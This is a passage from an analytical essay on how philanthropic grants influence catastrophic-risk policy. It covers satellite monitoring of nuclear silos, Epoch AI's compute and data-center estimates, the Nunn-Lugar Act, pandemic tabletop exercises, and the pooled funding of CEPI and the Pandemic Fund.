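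Independent analysts also depend on the companies that sell the images, whose largest customers include governments. In 2022 the US agency that runs spy satellites gave Maxar a contract worth up to $3.2 billion over ten years, and smaller ones to Planet and BlackSky. American law lets the government restrict what licensed companies collect or sell, and for more than two decades a separate rule kept detailed images of Israel off the market. In March 2025 Maxar cut off Ukrainian users of a US government program after the government suspended their access, and a think tank could lose its images the same way.

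European suppliers offer some protection. The EU's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images that show details about ten meters across, which is enough to follow construction at a known site but rarely enough to identify an unknown one. A donor could help by paying for archives and for images from several companies, so that others could recheck a finding after a seller had withdrawn its pictures.

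### The charge of duplicating the spies

American intelligence agencies have far better satellites than Planet, and they knew about the Chinese silos before newspapers reported them. After the second silo field became public, US Strategic Command, which commands US nuclear forces, wrote on social media that "the public has discovered what we have been saying all along". A foundation's money looks wasted if it only pays for findings the government already has.

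Intelligence agencies had not published the silos' locations, and doing so could have revealed how well their satellites could see. The outside researchers could publish their images, which let allies, journalists and members of Congress argue about the same evidence and let skeptics test the claim that the silos were real. When an agency publishes a conclusion without its evidence, the public has to trust the agency, and many people have not done so since the mistaken claims about Iraq's weapons.

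Publication also has drawbacks. The silo discoveries strengthened Americans who wanted more nuclear weapons, although most of the groups that found the silos favor arms control. Publishing a method also shows the state under observation what to hide. China may arrange its next domes less regularly or use structures that look more like warehouses. On balance the disclosures still seem worthwhile, because without them military planners would have reacted to the silos in secret, and the public would have had no way to challenge the planners' numbers.

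### Counting chips and data centers

The research institute Epoch AI does similar work on AI. It estimates how much computing power companies use to train their models, which is a rough guide to how capable the models will be. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave Epoch $4,132,488 in general support in 2025.

When a company publishes the details of a model, the calculation is simple. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data:

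operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and saw about 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10²³ operations. Companies have since stopped publishing these numbers for most leading models. Epoch can then work from the hardware:

operations = chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

Press reports and leaks suggested that GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, running for about 95 days at a third of that speed. That implies a total of about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, or 3.2 × 10²⁵ if the chips ran at half their peak speed. Both estimates are only as reliable as the reported and leaked figures.

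Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission. Epoch's estimates of training compute let outsiders see which models have probably passed that threshold. The Commission can demand exact numbers but does not have to share them, and CAISI has stopped publishing its research.

Epoch also tracks large data centers from satellite images, building permits and company statements. A data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so analysts can estimate its power use by counting the cooling units on and around the buildings. Dividing that power by what each chip needs, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, gives the number of chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, for example, 300 megawatts would run about 214,000 chips. If the chips were newer and actually needed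 2 kilowatts each, the number would fall to 150,000, though each chip would be faster.

As with the silos, the pictures show capacity but not contents. An analyst can see that a company has built a 300-megawatt site but can't tell whether the site is training a dangerous new model or answering customers' questions. That distinction would matter greatly if the United States and China ever agreed to limit training. The scientists in Venice asked governments and philanthropists to fund research on ways to verify claims about training, and inspectors could at least use outside estimates of data centers to decide where to go.

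Epoch's own independence came into question in late 2024, when it emerged that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems Epoch had built to test AI models, and had access to most of the problems. Epoch had not told all the mathematicians who wrote them, and it later admitted that it should have been more open. The episode didn't concern Epoch's computing estimates, but because it publishes figures on companies' secret projects, it needs readers to believe that no company has influenced them. A grant like Open Philanthropy's makes it easier to turn down the companies' money.

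## The case for steering public budgets with small grants

Some donors try to change particular lines in government budgets. They argue that public budgets are so much larger than their own that a private dollar does the most good when it influences public spending. Donors who fund satellite images and unofficial talks seldom have this aim, though such projects sometimes change what a government does.

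Suppose a $1 million grant raises the chance that Congress will approve a $1 billion program by one percentage point:

expected yield = change in chance × cost of the program = 0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million

On average, each private dollar then moves ten public dollars. But this result depends on the one percentage point, which is a guess. If the grant raises the chance by only a tenth of a point, the yield falls to $1 million, and the donor could have done as well by paying for the work directly.

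Experience doesn't help donors much in guessing how far a grant raises the chance that Congress approves a program. A donor who makes 100 such grants, each for a different program, spends $100 million and can expect one extra program if each grant adds one percentage point. Even then, there is a 37 percent chance of getting none. If each grant adds only a tenth of a point, there is still about a 10 percent chance of getting at least one. Congress would also approve some of the hundred programs without any help, and the donor couldn't tell which approvals the grants had caused.

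Public money has other uses too. If the new program does a fifth more good per dollar than what the money would otherwise have paid for, moving $10 million to it is worth only $2 million.

### The Nunn-Lugar Act

In November 1991 the Senate reversed its position in under two weeks and agreed to help the collapsing Soviet Union secure and destroy its nuclear weapons. The Nunn-Lugar Act, named after its sponsors, the Democrat Sam Nunn, who later co-founded NTI, and the Republican Richard Lugar, created the Pentagon's Cooperative Threat Reduction program. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Investments in Nuclear Security* (2012), a report that the foundation had funded "in turn led to" the law.

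In 1983, Carnegie started a grant program on avoiding nuclear war. With the MacArthur and W. Alton Jones foundations, it paid for research on "cooperative security", the idea that rival states should reduce their weapons jointly and openly. In 1989, MacArthur gave the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, $5 million over five years for such work. Ashton Carter of Harvard and his colleagues then wrote *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a study of how control over some 27,000 Soviet weapons could break down. They recommended an American assistance program.

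*Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis, 2013), a case study on Open Philanthropy's website, collects participants' accounts of what followed. In August 1991 Nunn was at a conference in Budapest when hard-liners tried to overthrow Gorbachev. He told Russia Matters that, as far as he could recall, Carnegie had sponsored the conference. He went on to Moscow, met Gorbachev and came home convinced that Washington had to act. That autumn he and Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, proposed humanitarian aid and help with weapons. The White House gave them little support, many members of Congress saw the plan as foreign aid, and Nunn and Aspin withdrew it around 13 November.

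On 19 November David Hamburg, Carnegie's president, brought Carter, William Perry of Stanford and John Steinbruner of Brookings to meet Nunn and Lugar. Carter presented the Harvard study and stayed to draft a bill with the senators' staff. Two days later he repeated the briefing to 16 senators over breakfast. The Senate approved $500 million by 86 votes to 8 on 25 November, and President Bush signed the law on 12 December, two weeks before the Soviet Union ceased to exist.

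### How much the grants explain

Nunn and Lugar called it the most abrupt change in Senate opinion they had seen, and they credited Carter's analysis with persuading their colleagues. But other things had changed besides the briefing: a Republican sponsor had joined, the new bill concentrated on weapons, and four Soviet visitors, including the deputy minister of atomic energy, had come to Washington by mid-November to ask for help. In a 1999 article, Lugar gave the credit to warnings from Russian leaders.

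Influence ran both ways between the senators and the researchers. The senators' staff were already working on a similar scheme when they met Carter. A former Harvard colleague of his said that Carter had not gone to pitch a program, and that Nunn's interest sharpened the focus of the research. The senators also already belonged to the Carnegie-funded circle of experts on proliferation, according to *Traits of contributors to a significant policy*, a case study on the Effective Altruism Forum.

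Soskis concludes that Nunn might have passed a similar bill without the study, but almost certainly not as fast. That seems right, though it means the value of the grants depends on what could have gone wrong if the bill had passed later. The Pentagon was slow to spend the first money, which made passing the bill sooner less valuable.

The yield formula gives a rough check. At its long-run average of just under $4 million a year, Carnegie would have spent about $32 million on nuclear work between 1983 and 1991. MacArthur's $5 million brings the total to $37 million, although some of Carnegie's money went to other projects, such as the seismometers in Kazakhstan. The Cato Institute's *Nunn-Lugar Act* puts the first year's funding at $400 million, which Congress let the Pentagon move from its operations and maintenance accounts. The grants had to raise the law's chance of passing by about nine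 percentage points to move as much public money as they cost. They probably raised the chance of a law passing that year by at least that much, and Congress went on to provide several hundred million dollars a year for decades.

By Lugar's count, the program had destroyed 768 land-based intercontinental missiles and 651 submarine-launched missiles by December 2009. Cato attacked the program as wasteful but accepted that even firm opponents of foreign aid had seen the value of the original emergency effort.

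### Rehearsing an epidemic

Biosecurity advocates have often tried to influence budgets through tabletop exercises, in which players act as officials responding to a scripted crisis. Researchers now at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security designed the first four exercises in the table, and NTI ran the other two with the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of leaders and officials.

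| Exercise | Main funder | Scenario | Players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Winter, June 2001 | Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism | Smallpox attack, first detected in Oklahoma City | Mostly former US officials, with Nunn as president |
| Atlantic Storm, January 2005 | Sloan Foundation, German Marshall Fund, NTI | Smallpox attacks in Europe, Turkey and the US | Current and former officials, with Madeleine Albright as US president |
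| Clade X, May 2018 | Open Philanthropy | Engineered virus that kills 150 million people in a year | Ten Americans, mostly former officials |
| Event 201, October 2019 | Open Philanthropy | New coronavirus that kills 65 million | Leaders from business, government and public health |
| Munich, March 2021 | Open Philanthropy | Attack with engineered monkeypox | Senior figures from government, science and industry |
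| Munich, February 2025 | NTI | Virus that extremists engineer with AI | Policymakers, technologists and security experts |

Dark Winter is the most famous of these exercises. Over three mock meetings of the National Security Council, smallpox spread to 25 states and 15 other countries. The players ran out of vaccine and argued over whether the president could take command of the states' National Guard troops. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter* lists among its findings that American hospitals and vaccine makers had no spare capacity for a sudden epidemic.

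The exercise's design partly determined its outcome. Lakoff explains in *Unprepared* that the designers based the disease's spread on a 1972 outbreak in Yugoslavia because it would produce a cascading crisis, not because it was the most likely case. Milton Leitenberg, an arms control scholar, objected that each patient in the exercise infected ten others, when the historical average was three, according to a 2006 Carnegie Endowment summary of his criticism. At the higher rate, one case leads to 1,000 new cases in the third round of infection, compared with 27 at the lower rate. The organizers could point to European outbreaks in which one patient might infect ten or more people. But a government that plans only for the worst case may buy too much of one vaccine and too little of everything else.

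### Smallpox vaccine and Dark Winter

Pitt Med, the medical magazine of the University of Pittsburgh, where Dark Winter co-designer Tara O'Toole had recently moved, reported that the government ordered new smallpox vaccine within a week of Vice President Dick Cheney's briefing on the exercise in September 2001. The claim is less impressive because the CDC had already hired the company Acambis in September 2000, nine months before the exercise, to make 40 million doses, according to a press release from the health department, HHS (2001).

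In September 2001 the CDC renegotiated its contract with Acambis, which agreed to deliver 54 million doses by late 2002 instead of 40 million by 2004. The briefing could therefore have produced at most 14 million extra doses and an earlier delivery date that month, and the attacks of 11 September were reason enough for both.

On 28 November, after the anthrax letters, Acambis won a $428 million contract to supply another 155 million doses, according to CIDRAP News' *Acambis wins new contract to supply 155 million doses of smallpox vaccine* (2001). That brought the planned stockpile to 286 million doses, enough for every American. If Dark Winter raised the chance of this order by even five percentage points, it produced about $21 million in expected spending, an excellent return for a two-day meeting. But the Oklahoma City institute that paid for the exercise ran on a special congressional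 appropriation, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *National Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism* (2010). Dark Winter is therefore better evidence for exercises than for philanthropy.

### Atlantic Storm and Clade X

Private donors sponsored Atlantic Storm, a smallpox exercise, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Atlantic Storm*. In the exercise, Turkey demanded vaccine from its NATO allies, while Madeleine Albright, playing the US president, faced a public unwilling to share it with countries that had opposed the Iraq war. Players found that nobody had a plan for dividing scarce vaccine, and several were surprised at how little their own countries held. Any effect on public budgets is hard to find. The clearest American step on sharing vaccine, a pledge to a world stockpile, came a month before the exercise, according to CIDRAP News' *Smallpox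 exercise shows shortages of vaccine* (2005).

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's 2018 pandemic exercise, Clade X, used an invented parainfluenza virus with parts of the deadlier Nipah virus. Tom Inglesby, the center's director, said in HeraldNet's *This mock pandemic killed 150 million people* that the organisers wanted to reach new decision-makers in the Trump administration. The center's *Clade X pandemic exercise highlights policies needed* (2018) sets out six goals, including the ability to make vaccines against new germs within months instead of years. In the same month as the exercise, the White House broke up the National Security Council unit responsible for global health security.

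The organisers had more success getting Congress to attend. NTI helped repeat the exercise for congressional staff that July, and CSIS's *Clade X Pandemic Simulation Exercise* describes another version with members of Congress. Susan Brooks, a Republican congresswoman who played in the original, co-sponsored the House version of a 2019 law renewing the government's main preparedness programs. But she was already working on biodefense, which is probably why the organisers invited her.

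### The warnings of 2019

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran Event 201 in New York on 18 October 2019 with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation, according to its *Players for Event 201, a pandemic exercise, include global business leaders* (2019). The scenario involved a coronavirus that spread more easily than SARS, partly through people with mild symptoms. The organisers urged governments and companies to plan together, keep trade moving and counter false information.

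From January to August 2019 the US health department had run a much larger exercise of its own, Crimson Contagion. Officials from 19 federal agencies and 12 states, along with hospitals and local health departments, practiced responding to a new flu that travelers brought from China. In the scenario it infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000. A draft report that October described confusion over which agency was in charge, and too little capacity to make masks, ventilators and other supplies.

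A few months later the same problems appeared in the response to COVID-19. Timing explains part of the failure, because Congress passed its spending bills in December 2019, when doctors in Wuhan began to see the first patients, and Event 201 could hardly have affected a budget. Timing explains less in the case of Crimson Contagion, whose organisers ran the stockpile and had known about many of the gaps for years. If the officials in charge could not act on their own exercise, their problem was not a lack of information, and another privately funded warning would probably have added little.

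The exercises also lacked much of what Nunn and Lugar had. The two senators took their colleagues a bill with a price, two sponsors and a defense law to attach it to, while Clade X ended with six broad goals. The Soviet Union was visibly falling apart in November 1991, whereas a pandemic was only a possibility in October 2019. Dark Winter attracted little notice in June 2001 and reached Cheney only after the September attacks. A small grant may have almost no effect for years and then a large one within a few weeks, if the work is ready when a crisis comes. Donors who hope for that should include the quiet years when they calculate the cost.

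Attending an exercise also doesn't determine what someone will later do. Anders Tegnell of the Swedish health board observed the Atlantic Storm exercise, and in 2020, as Sweden's state epidemiologist, he kept the country much more open than its neighbors.

### Accusations of a plot

Event 201 also fed conspiracy theories, which its funder had presumably not expected. On 24 January 2020 the conspiracy website InfoWars claimed that the Gates Foundation and others had predicted up to 65 million deaths from the new coronavirus. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security replied the same day, in its *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020), that it had made no prediction. Full Fact's *Event 201 didn’t predict the Covid-19 pandemic* notes that the exercise used different inputs from those observed in the real outbreak. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and others nevertheless treated the exercise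 as evidence that people had expected or planned the pandemic, according to Science Feedback.

Kennedy became US health secretary in 2025, which put him in charge of the department that Event 201's organisers most needed to persuade. Nobody can show that the exercise changed any of his decisions. But the realism that makes a scenario useful as a rehearsal also makes it good material for a conspiracy theory. The 2021 Munich exercise set its fictional monkeypox attack in May 2022, and it drew the same accusations after a real outbreak began to spread in Europe that month.

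### The 2025 exercise on AI

For the 2025 Munich exercise, NTI asked players to imagine that an extremist group had used AI to engineer a highly contagious virus. The players concluded that such misuse was a plausible near-term risk. Their report called for faster research on safeguards, national AI safety institutes with a focus on biosecurity, and the use of AI to prepare for pandemics. NTI then set up a forum for AI companies, scientists and officials. In June 2025 the forum issued a statement signed by Bengio and Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, among others. NTI presented it at talks on the Biological Weapons Convention in August.

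None of this yet shows an effect on public spending. The British and American institutes were testing models for biological dangers before the exercise, so the players recommended work that had partly begun. Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, announced in 2026, matches the idea of using AI for preparedness, but ministers had many other reasons to want one.

The exercise may have helped NTI attract private money. In 2026 OpenAI chose NTI as one of 14 grantees, for a project on sharing information about AI-related biological threats between countries and laboratories, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used*. OpenAI committed $1 million across the 14 grants, an average of about $71,000 each, plus credits for using its models. A project of that size could easily be worth its cost under the yield formula, but OpenAI is an awkward sponsor because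 it may face the rules that result from the work.

### Credit and the lobbying rules

The people best placed to explain a policy's origins often have a stake in the answer. Carnegie wrote its own account of Nunn-Lugar. Carter and Perry, who received the grants, later helped run the program at the Pentagon. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, Jane Wales, who had approved Carnegie's funding for Carter's work, went on to the National Security Council. Their careers suggest another way grants can influence government, by preparing people for office, but also mean that many of the witnesses were colleagues. Honest accounts can also contain errors. Carter and Perry date the Senate's vote to 28 November 1991, apparently by mistake, since that was Thanksgiving Day.

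Donors can also count the same success more than once. If Carnegie, MacArthur and W. Alton Jones each claimed the full $400 million, they would together claim $1.2 billion. Historians also write about grants that preceded a famous law, while few people study similar grants that led to nothing. An estimate of how much grants change the chance of success must include both groups.

The federal tax on lobbying limits how directly a private foundation can try to influence public spending. The designers of an exercise can still brief a vice president about a vaccine contract that an agency can already afford, because no legislation is involved. A foundation can also pay for a study that favors a bill, as long as the study presents the facts fully enough for readers to judge for themselves and doesn't urge readers to contact legislators. Experts may give a congressional committee technical advice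 if the committee asks in writing. Carter's briefing on Soviet weapons was close to ordinary research, whereas drafting the bill was closer to lobbying. But Harvard employed him, so Carnegie would probably have owed tax only if it had earmarked money for the drafting.

Donors can still do useful work within these rules, for example by reducing the uncertainty about CAISI's needs that led Obernolte to withdraw his amendment. Each percentage point added to the chance that CAISI gets the $100 million a year he proposed, instead of the $28 million requested, would add $720,000 a year in expected funding. Over the six years of the House bill, a $1 million grant would add as much expected funding as it cost if it raised that chance by about a quarter of a point. A private foundation can't pay someone to ask Congress for the $100 million, but it can pay for a public estimate of what testing the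 most advanced models would cost.

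## The case for pooling private and state money: CEPI and the Pandemic Fund

A donor who pays for a study or an exercise depends on a government to act on it. Some large foundations prefer to pool their money with governments and choose projects jointly. They argue that foundations can promise money early and accept failures that would embarrass a minister, while governments can supply sums that no foundation could sustain. Two pandemic preparedness funds provide a test of this argument. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) pays for vaccine development, and the Pandemic Fund at the World Bank helps poorer countries detect and contain outbreaks.

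### Vaccines that nobody orders in advance

A company that makes a vaccine against Nipah virus, which causes small but very deadly outbreaks in South Asia, has almost no customers until a large epidemic begins, when it is too late to start years of trials. Governments also have a reason to wait, since each would benefit from a vaccine that another country paid for. Canadian government scientists had a vaccine that protected monkeys from Ebola about a decade before the West African epidemic of 2014 to 2016, but nobody paid for large human trials until thousands of people were dying.

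Pooling also reduces each funder's risk of ending up with nothing. Suppose each experimental vaccine has a one in ten chance of reaching the market. A funder that backs one has a 90 percent chance of failure. If twenty funders each pay for a different one and share the results, the chance that all twenty fail is 12 percent, provided the failures are independent.

The idea of a common fund gained momentum at a World Health Organization meeting in Oslo in October 2015, according to *The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) and the Partnerships* (Halabi, Gostin and colleagues, 2023). India, Norway, the Gates Foundation, Wellcome and the World Economic Forum founded CEPI, which opened in January 2017 with $460 million of the $1 billion it wanted for its first five years. CEPI (2017) listed the first pledges.

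| Funder | Pledge at the launch |
|---|---|
| Japan | $125 million over five years |
| Norway | About $120 million over five years |
| Gates Foundation | $100 million over five years |
| Wellcome | $100 million over five years |
| Germany | $10.6 million for 2017, with more planned |

The two foundations supplied a little over two fifths of the money and promised it for the full five years, while Germany had committed itself to only one. The longer commitment was useful because a vaccine developer can't easily plan a trial around money that a parliament has to renew. But once the money was in the pool, the foundations took no more risk than the governments, since Norway and Wellcome would both lose money if a Lassa vaccine failed.

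CEPI is a Norwegian nonprofit association. It uses WHO's list of dangerous diseases as a starting point, calls for proposals and signs contracts with companies and universities. Funders choose only four of its board's twelve voting members, so a foundation that gives $100 million has much less say over how the money is spent than it would if it made the grants itself.

A typical award went to Minapharm, an Egyptian drug company, in August 2026. It will receive up to $16.5 million to take an Ebola vaccine through laboratory work and a first small trial in people, according to CEPI's *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials* (2026). Funders that promise "up to" an amount usually pay in stages and can stop if the results are poor.

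### What developers owe in return

CEPI's first access policy committed developers to terms on prices and intellectual property. In December 2018 the board replaced it with a general statement of principle. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), which had sat on the board for CEPI's first two years, objected in its *Open letter to CEPI Board Members* (2019) that the new policy no longer guaranteed affordable vaccines. It blamed the change on complaints from industry. CEPI replied that its commitment to access was the same but that the first policy had been too prescriptive and had put off potential partners, according to CIDRAP's *MSF questions affordable access to CEPI-supported vaccines*.

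Both accounts could be right. A strict price rule does little good if no capable company will accept it, but a loose one may leave the public paying twice, first for the research and then for the doses. The disagreement is about how much companies need CEPI's money.

Halabi and colleagues read 28 of CEPI's COVID-19 agreements with 17 partners and found that CEPI had won better access terms from small biotechnology firms and universities than from large companies. This is to be expected, since a small firm may have had no other funder, while governments were competing to pay the large ones. AstraZeneca, a large company, did promise to sell its vaccine without profit, but Halabi and colleagues attribute that largely to pressure from its university partners and their supporters. They interviewed only people from CEPI, so the companies' side is missing.

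CEPI, WHO and the vaccine fund Gavi then tried to pool vaccine buying as well, through COVAX. Rich countries were to buy through it alongside poor ones, but many bought directly from manufacturers instead. By March 2021 the United States alone had contracts for more than a billion doses. COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 and had shipped about 1.1 billion by mid-January 2022. CEPI had contractual rights to some vaccines but little power over governments that wanted the same doses for their own citizens.

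CEPI's later contracts look stronger on paper. An outside review published by CEPI (2025) examined its agreements on a vaccine for chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease. The agreements required the developer to keep a reserve of doses and to share revenue from sales in rich countries. The reviewers thought these terms fitted CEPI's access policy well. But everyone they interviewed inside CEPI said that turnover on the board's access committee, which reviews every funding agreement, had kept it from meeting regularly. In March 2020 MSF had cited this committee as grounds for cautious optimism.

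Outsiders can't check most of the contracts. The consumer group Public Citizen complained that CEPI's announcement of a partnership with the vaccine maker Moderna barely mentioned fair access and left it unclear who would own any resulting vaccines. Halabi and colleagues could judge the terms only because CEPI let them see unpublished documents. A pool that spends public money could reasonably publish the price and supply clauses, even if it kept the technical details secret.

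### Results and the 100 Days Mission

CEPI first aimed to have two promising vaccines ready against each of Lassa fever, Nipah and MERS (a respiratory disease caused by a coronavirus) before any epidemic. Nine years later, vaccines against all three are in clinical trials, but none is licensed. According to *The Trump Administration's Foreign Aid Review* (2025), a fact sheet that the health policy group KFF updated in August 2026, CEPI also helped seven COVID-19 vaccines get licensed and contributed to the first licensed chikungunya vaccine.

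These successes need some qualification. Governments put far more into several of the COVID-19 vaccines than CEPI did, and American regulators suspended the license of the chikungunya vaccine in August 2025 after reports of serious side effects. CEPI's best claim to success is the Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine. Halabi and colleagues cite an estimate that it saved six million lives in its first year, and even a small part of the credit for that would justify everything CEPI has spent.

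According to CEPI's *Management Response* (2025), its main goal since 2022 has been to cut vaccine development time to as little as 100 days after scientists identify a new virus. Governments in the G7 and G20 have endorsed this 100 Days Mission. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (2026), which tracks progress toward the goal, called the path "uneven and fragile". The Secretariat is due to close in March 2027, and in January it was still asking who would track progress afterwards.

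The Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which became public in mid-May 2026, is a hard test of pooled funding. It involves Bundibugyo virus, a less common relative of the virus behind the West African epidemic. CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026) reports more than 7,200 confirmed cases and over 3,500 deaths by 13 September, with no licensed vaccine. CEPI is backing five vaccines against the virus. The award for the fifth, to Minapharm, came more than 100 days after the outbreak became public, when that vaccine had not yet reached human trials.

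CEPI never promised that the 100-day system would be working by 2026, and it released money within days of the declaration of an international emergency. But scientists had identified Bundibugyo in 2007, and CEPI said at its launch that it would look into vaccines for several strains of Ebola. The virus had caused only a few small outbreaks, so it was presumably a low priority. A larger budget would have let CEPI work on more of its lower priorities before the emergency.

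### CEPI's replenishments and the falling private share

CEPI raises money in five-year rounds, and it asked for $3.5 billion for 2022 to 2026. Gates and Wellcome were the first to pledge, jointly promising $300 million in January 2022, according to Devex's *CEPI hopeful despite underwhelming replenishment*. Britain followed with £160 million and Japan with $300 million. The round raised about $1.5 billion, less than half the target, and about a fifth of that was private money. Several countries had again pledged for less than the full five years.

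The private share of everything CEPI has received is probably even lower. KFF puts American contributions at $217 million, about 6 percent of the total, which implies that CEPI has received around $3.6 billion. The two foundations pledged a combined $500 million in 2017 and 2022, or 14 percent of that, excluding any separate gifts during the pandemic. Governments gave most of the emergency money in 2020 and 2021, so the overall private share is below the share in either regular round.

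CEPI wants another $2.5 billion for 2027 to 2031. In May 2026 the European Union committed €73.7 million, half of it for 2026, before the new plan starts, and Singapore committed $12 million (CEPI 2026). In September Norway promised $106 million and Britain up to $134 million, while Ethiopia promised to continue its support without naming a sum (CEPI 2026). Together these pledges cover about an eighth of the target.

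Britain's offer of up to £100 million is at least £60 million below its last one. Norway's is one billion kroner, the same as in 2017, so inflation has cut its value. Neither Gates nor Wellcome appears to have announced a pledge for the new round by early December. If they repeated their $300 million and CEPI reached its target, the private share would be 12 percent.

The United States gave CEPI $100 million in fiscal 2024. The Trump administration has provided no regular funding since January 2025, though it pledged $50 million to CEPI's appeal for the Ebola outbreak. Congress still funded CEPI at the 2024 level in its 2026 law, but it made the money available for one year instead of the usual two, according to KFF's *Global Health Funding in the FY 2026 National Security, Department of State* (2026). Officials had paid none of it as of August, and any they had not committed by 30 September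 2026 has lapsed.

### How the Pandemic Fund works

The Pandemic Fund opened in 2022. It is a financial intermediary fund, which means the World Bank holds the donors' money and houses the staff, while a separate board decides how to spend it. A government applies together with an approved agency, such as WHO, the UN children's agency Unicef or a development bank. The agency receives the grant and runs the project with the country. The money pays for disease surveillance, laboratories and health worker training.

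Under the Pandemic Fund's founding rules, donor states have nine votes on the board and recipient states, which the fund calls co-investors, also have nine. Civil society has two votes. Foundations have one, which fits their share of the money. Gates, Rockefeller and Wellcome pledged a little over $40 million in 2022, about 3 percent of the roughly $1.4 billion the fund had at its launch.

The Pandemic Fund awarded $338 million in its first round of grants, in 2023. In the second round it awarded $418 million for 40 countries, on top of $129 million already approved for countries hit by mpox, according to the World Bank's *Pandemic Fund allocates second round of grants to boost pandemic preparedness*. In February 2026 the board awarded $499.6 million to 20 projects. The three rounds total $1.4 billion, 44 percent of which went to sub-Saharan Africa.

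A fourth round opened in April 2026 with up to $244 million. The Pandemic Fund's *Call for Proposals* limits it to 15 countries that face high risks and have never had a grant of their own. Each has an amount set aside, so it does not have to compete. The change suggests that competitive rounds had passed over some of the places most likely to miss an outbreak. That would not be surprising, since many of the countries the board had in mind are fragile states, and a government at war is badly placed to write a proposal and find co-financing.

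### What the $11.5 billion counts

The Pandemic Fund (2026) values its portfolio at $11.5 billion, of which only $1.4 billion is its own grants. The rest is $4.0 billion in co-investment from the recipient countries and $6.1 billion in co-financing from international partners.

The fund calls the other $10.1 billion "mobilized", which implies that the grants caused it. If they did, each dollar of grants brought in about seven more. But a country that was going to hire 500 health workers anyway can count their wages as its contribution to a project, and a development bank can do the same with a loan it had already planned. If a tenth of the $10.1 billion was new, each dollar of grants brought in 72 cents.

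Applicants also have a strong incentive to find as much matching money as they can, because countries asked for more than six times what the fund had available. The ratio of other money to grants was about seven to one in the first two rounds and, by the figures in a Pandemic Fund brief (2026), eight to one in the third. The fund may have become better at attracting partners, or applicants may have learned to count matching money more generously. Comparing recipients' health budgets with those of countries whose applications narrowly failed would help to show which explanation is right.

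The Pandemic Fund is small relative to the need. In 2022 the World Bank and WHO estimated that poorer countries lacked about $10.5 billion a year for pandemic preparedness. The fund has awarded a little over $400 million a year, or 4 percent of that. In 2024 it set out to raise another $2 billion. The Biden administration offered up to $667 million, on condition that other donors gave two dollars for every American dollar. NTI had earlier set a matching condition on private money to get governments to contribute to the IAEA's fuel bank. The other donors to the Pandemic Fund fell far short of the $1.33 billion needed to release the full American contribution.

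### Losing a large member

| | CEPI | Pandemic Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Private share | Over 40% in 2017, about 20% in 2022 | About 3% at the launch |
| Votes | Funders choose 4 of 12 | 9 donor states, 9 recipient states, 2 civil society, 1 foundations |
| What it buys | Vaccine development and trials | Surveillance, laboratories and trained staff |
| US contribution in fiscal 2024 | $100 million | $250 million |

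A state can leave either fund by not paying. The United States has supplied 6 percent of CEPI's lifetime income, but the missing $100 million a year is about a third of what the 2022 pledges supply in an average year. Gates and Wellcome together pledged $60 million a year, and would have to give more than two and a half times as much to replace the American money.

The Pandemic Fund is more exposed to US cuts. According to KFF's companion fact sheet on health security, the administration has cancelled or suspended contributions to both funds. The United States gave the Pandemic Fund $250 million in fiscal 2024, more than the fund's entire fourth round and six times what the three foundations initially pledged.

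When money runs short, CEPI has to protect the trials it has begun and start fewer new ones, because a vaccine trial that stops halfway may produce no usable result. A laboratory equipped by the Pandemic Fund still exists after the grant ends, but it is not much use if nobody pays the technicians. In principle the recipient government takes over their pay, which is the best reason for asking it to invest from the beginning.

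When the United States stopped paying, CEPI could still run its trials with other members' money. A company or laboratory with a single American grant had no such backup. A foundation that joins a pool therefore gives up most of its control over its projects but gains some protection if another funder withdraws.

### Whether the foundations brought the governments in

Governments and foundations announced their pledges together at CEPI's launch, so the order of events doesn't show that private money attracted the public money, as supporters of pooling often assume. Four expert reports on the Ebola epidemic had already called for a new system to develop vaccines against epidemic diseases, and Norway was one of CEPI's founders. The foundations brought scientific staff and a firm five-year promise, which may still have made it easier for Japan and Germany to join an organization with no track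 record.

In 2022 the foundations pledged first, with $300 million. But Britain was hosting the fundraising summit and Japan had paid into CEPI from the beginning, so both would very probably have pledged something anyway. The round also fell far short of its target.

The current round comes closest to testing whether governments need a private lead, because several have pledged before either Gates or Wellcome. Norway has offered the same amount in kroner as in 2017, when the two foundations were promising $200 million alongside it, which suggests that Norway, at least, does not need one. Britain's smaller offer is more simply explained by its general cuts to foreign aid, though it could also reflect the lack of a private lead.

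States built the Pandemic Fund with almost no private seed money, but they did so after COVID-19 had killed millions of people and while every finance ministry was thinking about pandemics. CEPI's founders had a less severe crisis to motivate governments, so the foundations' $200 million probably mattered more there. If so, a foundation helps a pooled fund most in the fund's first few years, before governments are used to contributing. Another $100 million for CEPI now would pay for useful trials, but there is little reason to expect it to bring in more public money.

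## The case for leaving the work to governments

Some critics think private donors should have little or no part in preventing catastrophes. They see protection from war, epidemics and dangerous technology as a duty the state owes to everyone equally, like policing. On this view, deciding which risks to guard against, and how much money or freedom to give up in return, is a political choice, and a rich person should have no more say in it than anyone else. By this standard even CEPI is suspect, because two foundations help decide which diseases get a vaccine.

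### Powers that only states have

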